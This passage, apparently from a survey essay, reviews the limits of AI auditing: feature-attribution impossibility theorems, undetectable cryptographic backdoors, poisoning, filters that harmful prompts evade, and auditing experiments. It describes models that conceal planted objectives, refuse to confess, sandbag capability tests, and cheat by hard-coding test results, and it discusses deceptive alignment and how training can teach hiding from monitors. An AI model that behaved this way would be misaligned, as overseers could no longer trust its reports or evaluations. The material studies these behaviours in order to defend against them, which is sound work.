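Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this by treating the person who reads the scores as someone running a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, for instance that its output doesn't depend on a certain feature there, or that it varies substantially. The test turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping that hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*. The theorem states that no test based on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to do better:

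specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

with each measured on the model that the test handles worst. In the example, the reader sees a score of 1 for both *f* and *g*. A reader who answers "rising" 80% of the time when the score is 1 will be right about *f* 80% of the time and right about *g* 20% of the time.

The proof assumes that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, like *g*, which ordinary neural networks can represent. It also assumes that the question concerns only a neighbourhood of the input, and that some of the baseline lies outside it. Changing a model outside the neighbourhood can then give it any score without affecting how it behaves near the input.

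If the first assumption fails, the scores may be reliable. For example, when a model is linear and the input lies above the baseline, a positive score means that raising the feature raises the output. But preferring simple models isn't enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues show that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong.

This is a worst-case theorem, so it leaves open whether networks trained in practice behave like *g*. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, including wine measurements and small photographs. They then compared the SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features with whether the network's output was rising or falling, and whether it was flat or varying.

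SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common, and a guesser who favoured that answer could have done the same. For these questions, the bad cases were not rare and arose without an attacker looking for them.

### Methods outside the theorem

A gradient is the slope of the output at the input itself, which shows how the output responds to a very small change. Gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and in the table they distinguish *f* from *g* and the flat model from the one that rises and falls. But as Bilodeau and colleagues note, gradients give very local information, which can be misleading about larger changes. At *t* = 0.7 the slope of *g* is 2, but raising *t* to 1 lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.

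Someone who wants to know what happens when *t* changes can also change *t* and observe the output. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than 2 per unit of *t*, and an auditor wants to know whether it moves by 0.1 or more anywhere within 0.5 of the input. Twelve evenly spaced queries across that range, compared with the output for the original input, are enough. Every point is within 0.046 of a query, and the output can move by at most 0.092 over that distance, so a change of 0.1 would still be visible at the nearest query.

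Bilodeau and colleagues prove that simple repeated querying can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. But the number of queries grows quickly when many features can change at once. Trying every combination of three values for each of ten features takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries, and each further feature triples the number. A lender could easily run 59,049 queries on a small credit model. Nobody could run the number required for every pixel of a photograph, but an auditor could ask a narrower question, such as how the output changes when only the watermark is removed.

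The auditor also has to know how sharply the model's output can change. A model that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password changes abruptly at a single point, so auditing it would take an enormous number of queries. Querying is a good way to learn how a model responds to a feature near a given input, but it isn't a general method of finding hidden behaviour.

The shared-limit reply therefore fails at its second line, the claim that no rival method can do what the theorem rules out. If a lender wants to tell applicants whether more savings would help, the theorem is a reason to query the model rather than use SHAP. That reason holds even though querying has limits too, because those limits are different and a lender whose model uses ten features can work within them.

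The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, but people who learn of it from a loose summary can miss this. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Their advice is still sound. Every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them, including the choice of baseline. In the example above, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.75 would change *g*'s score from 1 to −0.5.

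Attribution methods do share other faults. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor measures a patient's temperature plus some interference, and a second measures only the interference. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so these methods give the second sensor importance, even though its reading alone reveals nothing about the patient. This could mislead a doctor looking for signs of illness, but not an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, because the model does use the second sensor.

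### Rankings that change with retraining

People often use attribution scores to rank features by importance, which is a problem when features are strongly correlated. If income and debt carry much the same information, a model can predict defaults about equally well from either. Training involves random choices, so the model may rely more on income after one run and more on debt after another.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on debt. A faithful ranking follows the model's own scores, a stable one is the same for every trained model, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. (Completeness in SHAP's sense is unrelated.) The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put either income or debt first.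 Suppose it puts income first. If the ranking is stable, income comes first for both models. But the second model relies more on debt, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in the Lean proof language.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and in one breast cancer dataset, pairs of models disagreed about the order of correlated features up to 48% of the time. Their formulas for the size of the effect are less reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, the simplest formula predicts that one type of model will use the favoured feature 5.26 times as much as the other feature, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5.

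The recommended remedy is to average the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1%. But equally important features then tie, so the ranking is no longer complete.

*Signal or noise* found a similar result for heart recordings. It compared neural networks that learned the same task from the same recordings but started from different random seeds. They all performed well, but their maps of which parts of the recording mattered had an average correlation of only 0.52. The average correlation was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts should matter.

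How much this matters depends on what people want to explain. A bank auditing its deployed model needs a ranking faithful to that model, but doesn't need stability. If the ranking changes after retraining, the model may really have changed, and the bank should repeat the audit. But a cardiologist who wants to learn which part of a heartbeat indicates disease should be suspicious of an answer that depends on the random seed. The same applies to a regulator who approves one model based on an audit of another.

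### Advice that has to jump

Some explanations are meant to give recourse, telling people what they could change to get a better decision. Many researchers also want explanations to be robust, so that two nearly identical applicants don't get very different advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

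The model can be as simple as *f*(*x*) = *x*². Suppose people can move *x* by at most 1 in either direction and want to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 changes the output by 2*x* + 1, which is enough if *x* is at least −0.25. Moving left by 1 is enough if *x* is at most 0.25. The advice must therefore be "left" below −0.25 and "right" above 0.25, and either works in between. If the advice is a number that changes smoothly with *x*, negative for left and positive for right, it must be zero somewhere in between, and zero doesn't indicate a direction.

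Van Erven had trouble getting a Dutch railway card because an automatic check kept rejecting his photograph. This inspired an experiment with a program that accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two other well-known methods all gave every pixel about the same score. None of these results showed how to get the picture accepted, although darkening the background would have worked.

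Again, the limit is less general than it first appears. Counterfactual explanations, which find the nearest input that would be accepted, always give recourse when it is possible, though a small change in the input can change the explanation abruptly. If the accepted inputs form a convex region (one with no dents or holes), these explanations are robust as well. An explanation can also list every option, for instance "make the background lighter or darker", which reduces the need for abrupt changes.

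Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come before robustness when the two conflict, which seems right for an applicant. Two people on either side of a dividing line may get opposite advice, and that advice may serve both of them well.

### Many explanations of one network

Attribution scores describe how inputs relate to outputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the algorithm that the network runs. Nanda lists practical difficulties with this, but there may also be no single algorithm to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual standards pick out a single explanation, which is to say whether the explanation is identifiable in the sense used earlier.

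The experiments used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A". Researchers usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it computes.

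Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, making more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including at least one for each algorithm.

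As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the main experiments had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

These results come from experiments on toy networks, not a theorem about language models. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still tiny by modern standards. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

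To check whether a network runs an algorithm, researchers map the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The map itself can then perform the algorithm's computation, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner can produce any behaviour while ignoring the reward.

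Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, because they hypothesise that networks store concepts in a simple linear form. That is an inductive bias, and we can trust the explanation only as far as we trust that hypothesis.

The lack of a unique explanation may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. If all the explanations of a model predict the same behaviour, a developer can use any of them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the explanations can't differ in any way that matters to the user. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and two explanations that match on every tested prompt may differ on others. A developer who uses one of them to conclude that the model has no dangerous mechanism needs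 a reason to reject the other.

### How faithful an explanation needs to be

A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced a model's output, but people easily mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because they would trust the model more when the highlighted words were meaningful, but the highlights would not show how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both human approval and users' performance as measures of faithfulness. People can make the same mistake about the reasoning that language models write out before answering.

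They also think researchers have been too quick to dismiss methods because of a single counterexample. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. Some later work on mechanistic explanations has the same aim. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the standard test for these explanations is all or nothing, and suggests measuring distances instead.

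This is a shared-limit reply, and it is a good defence of imperfect methods in general. It doesn't defend any particular method, because each method has to be measured before it can be graded, and it may do poorly. When Bilodeau and colleagues measured how well SHAP and Integrated Gradients revealed the direction of a feature's effect, the methods did about as well as guessing.

A faithfulness score is most useful when people can check the explanation before acting on it. Suppose a method is faithful 95% of the time. An engineer looking for the cause of an error can change the part of the input that the explanation identifies and see whether the error goes away. A wrong explanation wastes a few minutes. A lender that sends the explanations to 1,000 rejected applicants will mislead about 50 of them. That may or may not be acceptable, but the lender knows the approximate number in advance.

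The average is much less useful to a judge who has one defendant's predicted risk of reoffending and an explanation of that prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg use this case to argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. The judge needs to know whether the method is reliable for cases like this one, which is why grading the method by kind of input matters.

An auditor trying to show that a model has no hidden bias needs even more from the method. If the bias affects 2% of decisions, they could all fall within the 5% that the method explains wrongly. They probably will if someone has designed the model to hide the bias, and Fokkema and colleagues cite work showing that people can use explanations of this kind to do so. A high score on ordinary models is therefore poor evidence that the method will correctly explain a model built to produce misleading explanations.

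## Proofs about undetectable backdoors and harmful prompts

Someone who wants a model to mislead its auditors can also use cryptography to hide a backdoor in it. Under assumptions most cryptographers accept, some backdoors are impossible to find with any realistic amount of computing. But each proof concerns a particular task, and a defender can sometimes succeed at a different one, such as removing a backdoor without looking for it.

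Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but this shows only how the model treats typical customers. The company may have planted a backdoor that gets any application approved after a small change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell approvals to applicants the bank would otherwise turn down.

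### What the bank can't find

The company keeps a secret key, which it uses to work out what to change. The backdoor is undetectable if the backdoored model is computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained one. How far the company can achieve this depends on what the bank can see.

If the bank has only black-box access, the company can put an undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on them. The bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored and honest models disagree, and seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help it make another. If the bank could read the weights, it might notice the backdoor, because the theorem's guarantee of undetectability covers only black-box access, but it still couldn't produce an application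 that triggers the backdoor.

The backdoor in the white-box theorem is much harder to detect, but the theorem applies to far fewer models. The bank now sees the architecture, the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The company must run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and can tamper only with the random numbers. Still, no feasible test for a backdoor can do noticeably better than guessing.

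This theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden layer's weights are random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For another, it assumes that a faint pattern involving a few of many noisy measurements is hard to find.

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find doctored inputs that work better than those the key provides. The bank's model would be easy to fool, but the company's secret wouldn't be the main reason.

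Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result in which the key does give its holder an advantage. Their backdoor lets the holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. It works in deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses the input.
- The later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

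If the first layer reduces *n* numbers to *m*, even a detector with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing a million numbers to a hundred would make this limit 1%. If backdoored and honest models were equally common, the detector would then be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

More computing doesn't help because honest networks of this kind contain such pairs of inputs too, though nobody can feasibly find them. A backdoored network differs from an honest one mainly in what its maker knows, and inspecting the network can't reveal that. (An honest maker could use the same secret to prove who trained the model.)

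None of this is yet a proof about a language model trained in the ordinary way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the white-box theorem from 2022 needs weights from a known random distribution as a baseline for comparison with a backdoored model. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a large trained model. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a recent extension to trained image classifiers and an earlier one to language models. The earlier one relies on very inefficient cryptography, and even its models without backdoors must contain scrambled circuits. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 paper left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general. The lack of a proof doesn't mean that anyone could find a backdoor in an ordinarily trained language model.

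### Controlling the training

The bank may be able to avoid the problem by checking the training instead of the model. Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran an agreed computation correctly. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or get them from a source it trusts, because tampering with those numbers is all the white-box backdoor needs. Producing the proof takes the company much more work than the training alone. The method also suits a bank that is only renting computers better than one that is paying for expertise, because a bank that lacks the expertise doesn't know which algorithm the company should run.

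Training the finished model a little more may also fail to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that any network can be turned into a somewhat larger one that gives exactly the same answers and does not change under further training by the standard method.

The bank could also make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers. This neutralises the backdoor if the noise is large compared with the change that triggers it. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor triggered by a bigger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

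### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as it can recognise when an input is triggering one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how the inputs are distributed, and an original function *f* from some class of functions that answer 0 or 1.
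2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It has to differ from *f* on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which. Each is equally likely.

The defender has white-box access and can also draw random inputs. The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that disagree on one input and call either one the original.

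The result depends on how varied the class of functions is. Its VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. Agarwal's systems, which output 1 for inputs above some number θ and 0 for the others, have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single input either label, but they can't give 1 to a smaller input and 0 to a larger one. If *d* is the VC dimension, a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

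max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ(*d*ε) means some quantity proportional to *d*ε, up to constant factors. The defender therefore does well when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million. The defender can label about two million random inputs with the suspect function and learn a new function from them. The chance that *f*\* differs from *f* on any of these inputs is at most 20%. If it doesn't, the new function approximates *f*, and its answer on the input in question will be wrong at most 0.05% of the time. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote, so the runs that did include such an input are unlikely to decide the result. If the vote contradicts the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger. The defender will lose the game only about 0.15% of the time.

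This method can take exponentially long, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class can be learned efficiently. Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a billion reaches a particular leaf thirty tests down. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an ordinary input has less than a one in a million chance of needing that many tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a deep leaf, so the defender can count the tests and reject any input that needs too many.

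No efficient method can detect backdoors in every Boolean circuit of reasonable size, a class about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart two that behave identically. Under these assumptions, an attacker can choose a circuit and a backdoored version that differ on a single input. Even with the whole circuit and that input, an efficient defender can detect the backdoor only negligibly better than by tossing a coin.

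That is a worst-case result about a very large class. A defence may still work on most of the networks people train, but a proof that it works on all of them must use some fact that distinguishes them from circuits in general.

### Getting a clean answer

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

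Suppose a taxi fare is £3 plus £2 a mile, and a model gives the right fare for every distance except seven miles, where it has a backdoor. A user who wants the seven-mile fare can ask about two other distances chosen at random, say two miles (£7) and five miles (£13), and extend the line through them to get £17. The user never asks about seven miles, so the backdoor doesn't affect the answer. If the model is wrong about a few other distances too, the user can repeat this with several pairs and take the median.

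The actual method handles functions of many features. It needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least about one example per feature. But the method magnifies small errors, so for a fare that depended on 100 features, guaranteeing an answer within £1 would require the model to be accurate to about a twentieth of a penny on most inputs. The inputs must also follow a known distribution.

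The main assumption is that actual fares follow something close to a straight line. The company that supplied the model can be as malicious as it likes. The model must also be accurate on average, which the user can easily check with a sample. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they let the attacker choose the input, but the attacker has no control over what the right answers are. They also guarantee something different, which is that the answer hardly depends on anything the supplier did, though it may still be wrong. The method would be hard to apply to a chatbot, since nobody knows a simple formula for the right answers to people's requests.

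### Backdoors that come from data

The bank's supplier controls the whole model, but many attackers control only some of its training data. For example, they may contribute to a public dataset that a developer later uses. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such attackers can't use cryptography to stop a defender from learning which inputs are triggers. The proof is short:

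1. The attacker has a secret rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. The poisoned data pair triggers with a bad response and other inputs with normal responses.
2. If the attack works, training on these examples produces a model that gives the bad response to new triggers but not to other inputs.
3. That model's responses show which inputs are triggers. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples.
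4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the second step fails and the attacker doesn't get a working backdoor. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help, because information about the key can reach the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed response to triggers, while the defender trained a separate copy of the original model to detect triggers. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's and defender's models classified new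 lists with the following accuracy, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to chance on the easy rule as well, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Because the lists had only 16 numbers, this shows that ordinary training fails on the hard rule, but not that every algorithm would.

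Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers were a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks' designers had made them hard to detect with particular methods, but a defender could still learn their rules from examples.

The defender's main problem is getting the examples. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves when the user types a particular 12-character password. Anyone who has seen a few prompts that trigger it can soon work out the password, but a tester who has seen none may never find one. The theorem covers only the case where the tester already has examples. Kaneko states that learning the rule is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor, and that examples usually come from deliberate attempts to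 break a model or from investigating an incident.

Another experiment gives some idea of how hard it is to get examples from the model itself. An input was a trigger only if it contained every string in a set, and a search program looked for inputs that produced the bad response. With one or two strings, the defender did as well with these examples as with correctly labelled ones. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search program also knew which bad response to look for, which a real defender might not.

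A defender who can recognise the bad response can judge a given input more simply by running the model on it in a sandbox. Kaneko's theorem is more useful when the defender has examples from an incident and wants a rule for blocking similar inputs before they reach the model.

The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because it doesn't cover the attacks they consider. In those attacks, the attacker tampers with the random numbers, alters the model directly or, in Christiano and colleagues' game, chooses the whole function. Kaneko also excludes attackers who design training inputs around a secret key, if those inputs differ from the ones on which the backdoor is supposed to work.

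### Training as the attacker

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They studied backdoors because they were worried about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model will behave well in training so that it can later act against its developers' wishes. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a reliably well-behaved model to the original function and a deceptive model to the backdoored function. The trigger corresponds to any input that suggests to the model that training is over.

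In this analogy, ordinary training is the attacker. According to ARC, "an unconstrained adversary will always win", but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The game constrains the attacker by choosing the trigger at random. But a deceptive model would respond to evidence that it is no longer in training, and that evidence isn't chosen at random.

The theorem about VC dimension looks encouraging at first. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of parameters, and developers often use more training data for larger models. If a deceptive model misbehaved too often for the theorem to apply, it would probably also misbehave during training, which would correct it. So it is reasonable to assume ε is small enough for the defender to win.

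However, the defender's method may not carry over to deception that arises in ordinary training. The defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers and checks whether they agree with it. If ordinary training produced one deceptive model, a similar process might well produce others, and they would all agree. Preferring simpler or more general models may not help either, because deception could follow from a very general way of pursuing goals. ARC has more hope for defences that look at how a model reaches its answer, such as counting a decision tree's questions, though few exist so far. If a defender could recognise the part of a model that detects whether it is in training, it wouldn't matter how the trigger arose.

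The theorem about circuits is less worrying than it looks, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in the proof. But large networks are hard to understand even when nobody has scrambled them. Developers can watch the whole training process, an advantage the defender in the game lacks. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger, and ARC suggests that records of training might help in a similar way, though nobody has yet shown how.

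Training doesn't deliberately design backdoors as a cryptographer would, but it can still favour concealment. As an earlier section explained, rewarding a model whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong can teach it to hide things from that monitor. The result would be more like the published attacks that Kaneko tested, which could evade particular detectors, than like a backdoor that no feasible test can find. A detector not used in training might therefore still work. A capable model could make detection harder by choosing a trigger that testers can't imitate, such as convincing evidence of an event that hasn't happened yet.

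The analogy is therefore a reason to look for deception in several ways and to keep some detectors out of training, but it is little help in estimating how likely deception is. A later section describes experiments in which auditors looked for objectives that other researchers had planted.

### Filters that are faster than the model

Cryptography also limits the filters that companies put in front of a model to block harmful prompts. These filters are usually much smaller than the model and use much less compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that get the model to produce harmful outputs, but that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

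The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them. Other versions of the theorem allow the filter any feasible amount of time, but in those the model shares a key with malicious users or has a public key that they can use. Another theorem, about filters that check outputs, covers filters that run for longer than the model, but assumes that neither can access the standard that determines which outputs are harmful.

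Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorem shows only that some models defeat every fast filter. They accept that the model in their proof may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptographic systems have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, an attacker exploited such a weakness to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. That is a good reason for companies not to claim that a filter catches everything, but it doesn't show how often filters fail on the chatbots people use now. Companies have to find that out by testing.

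The theorem also doesn't rule out other defences. A company could use a filter as slow as the model, though this might double its costs, and it would need a reason to trust the filter. It could also use the probes that Nanda recommends, which take little compute and, unlike Ball and colleagues' filters, have access to the model's internal activity. The theorem doesn't show that probes must miss the same prompts, though they might.

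### Who supplied the model

How much the backdoor theorems matter depends largely on who could have planted a backdoor. A bank that buys a model from a company it doesn't trust may face an opponent who can deliberately pick the worst case, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe. A developer that trains its own model has to worry more about poisoned data, to which Kaneko's theorem applies, and about employees or software tampering with the training.

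Suppose the bank is choosing a way to inspect the model. The black-box theorem is a good reason to ask for the weights, because it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read them. If the white-box theorem covers the model, the shared-limit reply is correct. That theorem applies to every feasible way of reading the weights, including interpretability, so it gives no reason to prefer one method over another.

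But the bank can't decide from the reply whether to use the model. All the scanners miss the same backdoors, so the bank has to gain confidence another way, such as by supplying the random numbers and checking the training.

It could also buy a second model from an unrelated supplier and have staff review every application on which the two disagree. Unless the suppliers were working together, an application doctored for one model would be unlikely to fool the other. This could take a lot of staff time, though, because two models without backdoors that are each 90% accurate may disagree on up to one application in five.

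## Experiments with models whose faults are known

The backdoor theorems concern what a skilled attacker could hide, so they don't give the rate at which auditors miss faults in the models that companies train. Researchers can measure something close to that rate by planting faults in models, keeping the details from the auditors and counting how many the auditors miss. They call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals.

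### Hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. That is encouraging, but one fault in one model isn't enough to estimate how often teams would find such faults, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. The test also included no harmless models made to look suspicious, so it didn't show whether the teams would raise false alarms.

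Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and had an AI agent audit them. Each model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The gentler method used only examples of evasive answers, and the harsher one also penalised confessions.

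The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten behaviours the model might have, and the run counted as a hit if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every model and tool.

| Extra tool | Access | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Getting the model to continue raw text, with a second AI writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
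| Getting it to write the user's next message, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its reply, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Those three methods without the help | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Pushing its internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools didn't consistently do better here, although the theorem about tests that a model can recognise is a reason to expect them to, because they supply evidence that behaviour lacks. On the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the gentler training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the average hit rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the gentler training, and they lowered the hit rate by nearly four points on models given the harsher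 training.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers models that behave identically in every test. The planted behaviours did show up in conversation if the auditor raised the right subject, so black-box tools could detect them. The agent also used white-box evidence badly. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A white-box tool picked out internal features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing models towards honesty was counterproductive, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead.

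How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the hit rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the harsher training. On the hardest type, nine of twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested the tools only on the easiest models would have trusted them far too much.

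These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted fault. The scoring is also generous. An agent that always names ten suspicions would name ten for a harmless model, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

### Deliberate underperformance

Developers often decide what safeguards a model needs by testing whether it can do dangerous things, such as hacking. Concealing abilities in these tests is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. One team prepared five models, and another team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

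This game did include harmless models, and the first team gave some of them odd behaviors to make them look suspicious. The auditors had every model's weights and could compare each one's results with those of a small model they knew was harmless. In the first round, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, but couldn't train the models. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could train them. To win, they had to give a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% for each of the two sandbagging models and at most 50% for each of the three harmless ones.

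| Model | What it really did | Auditors' probability, round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

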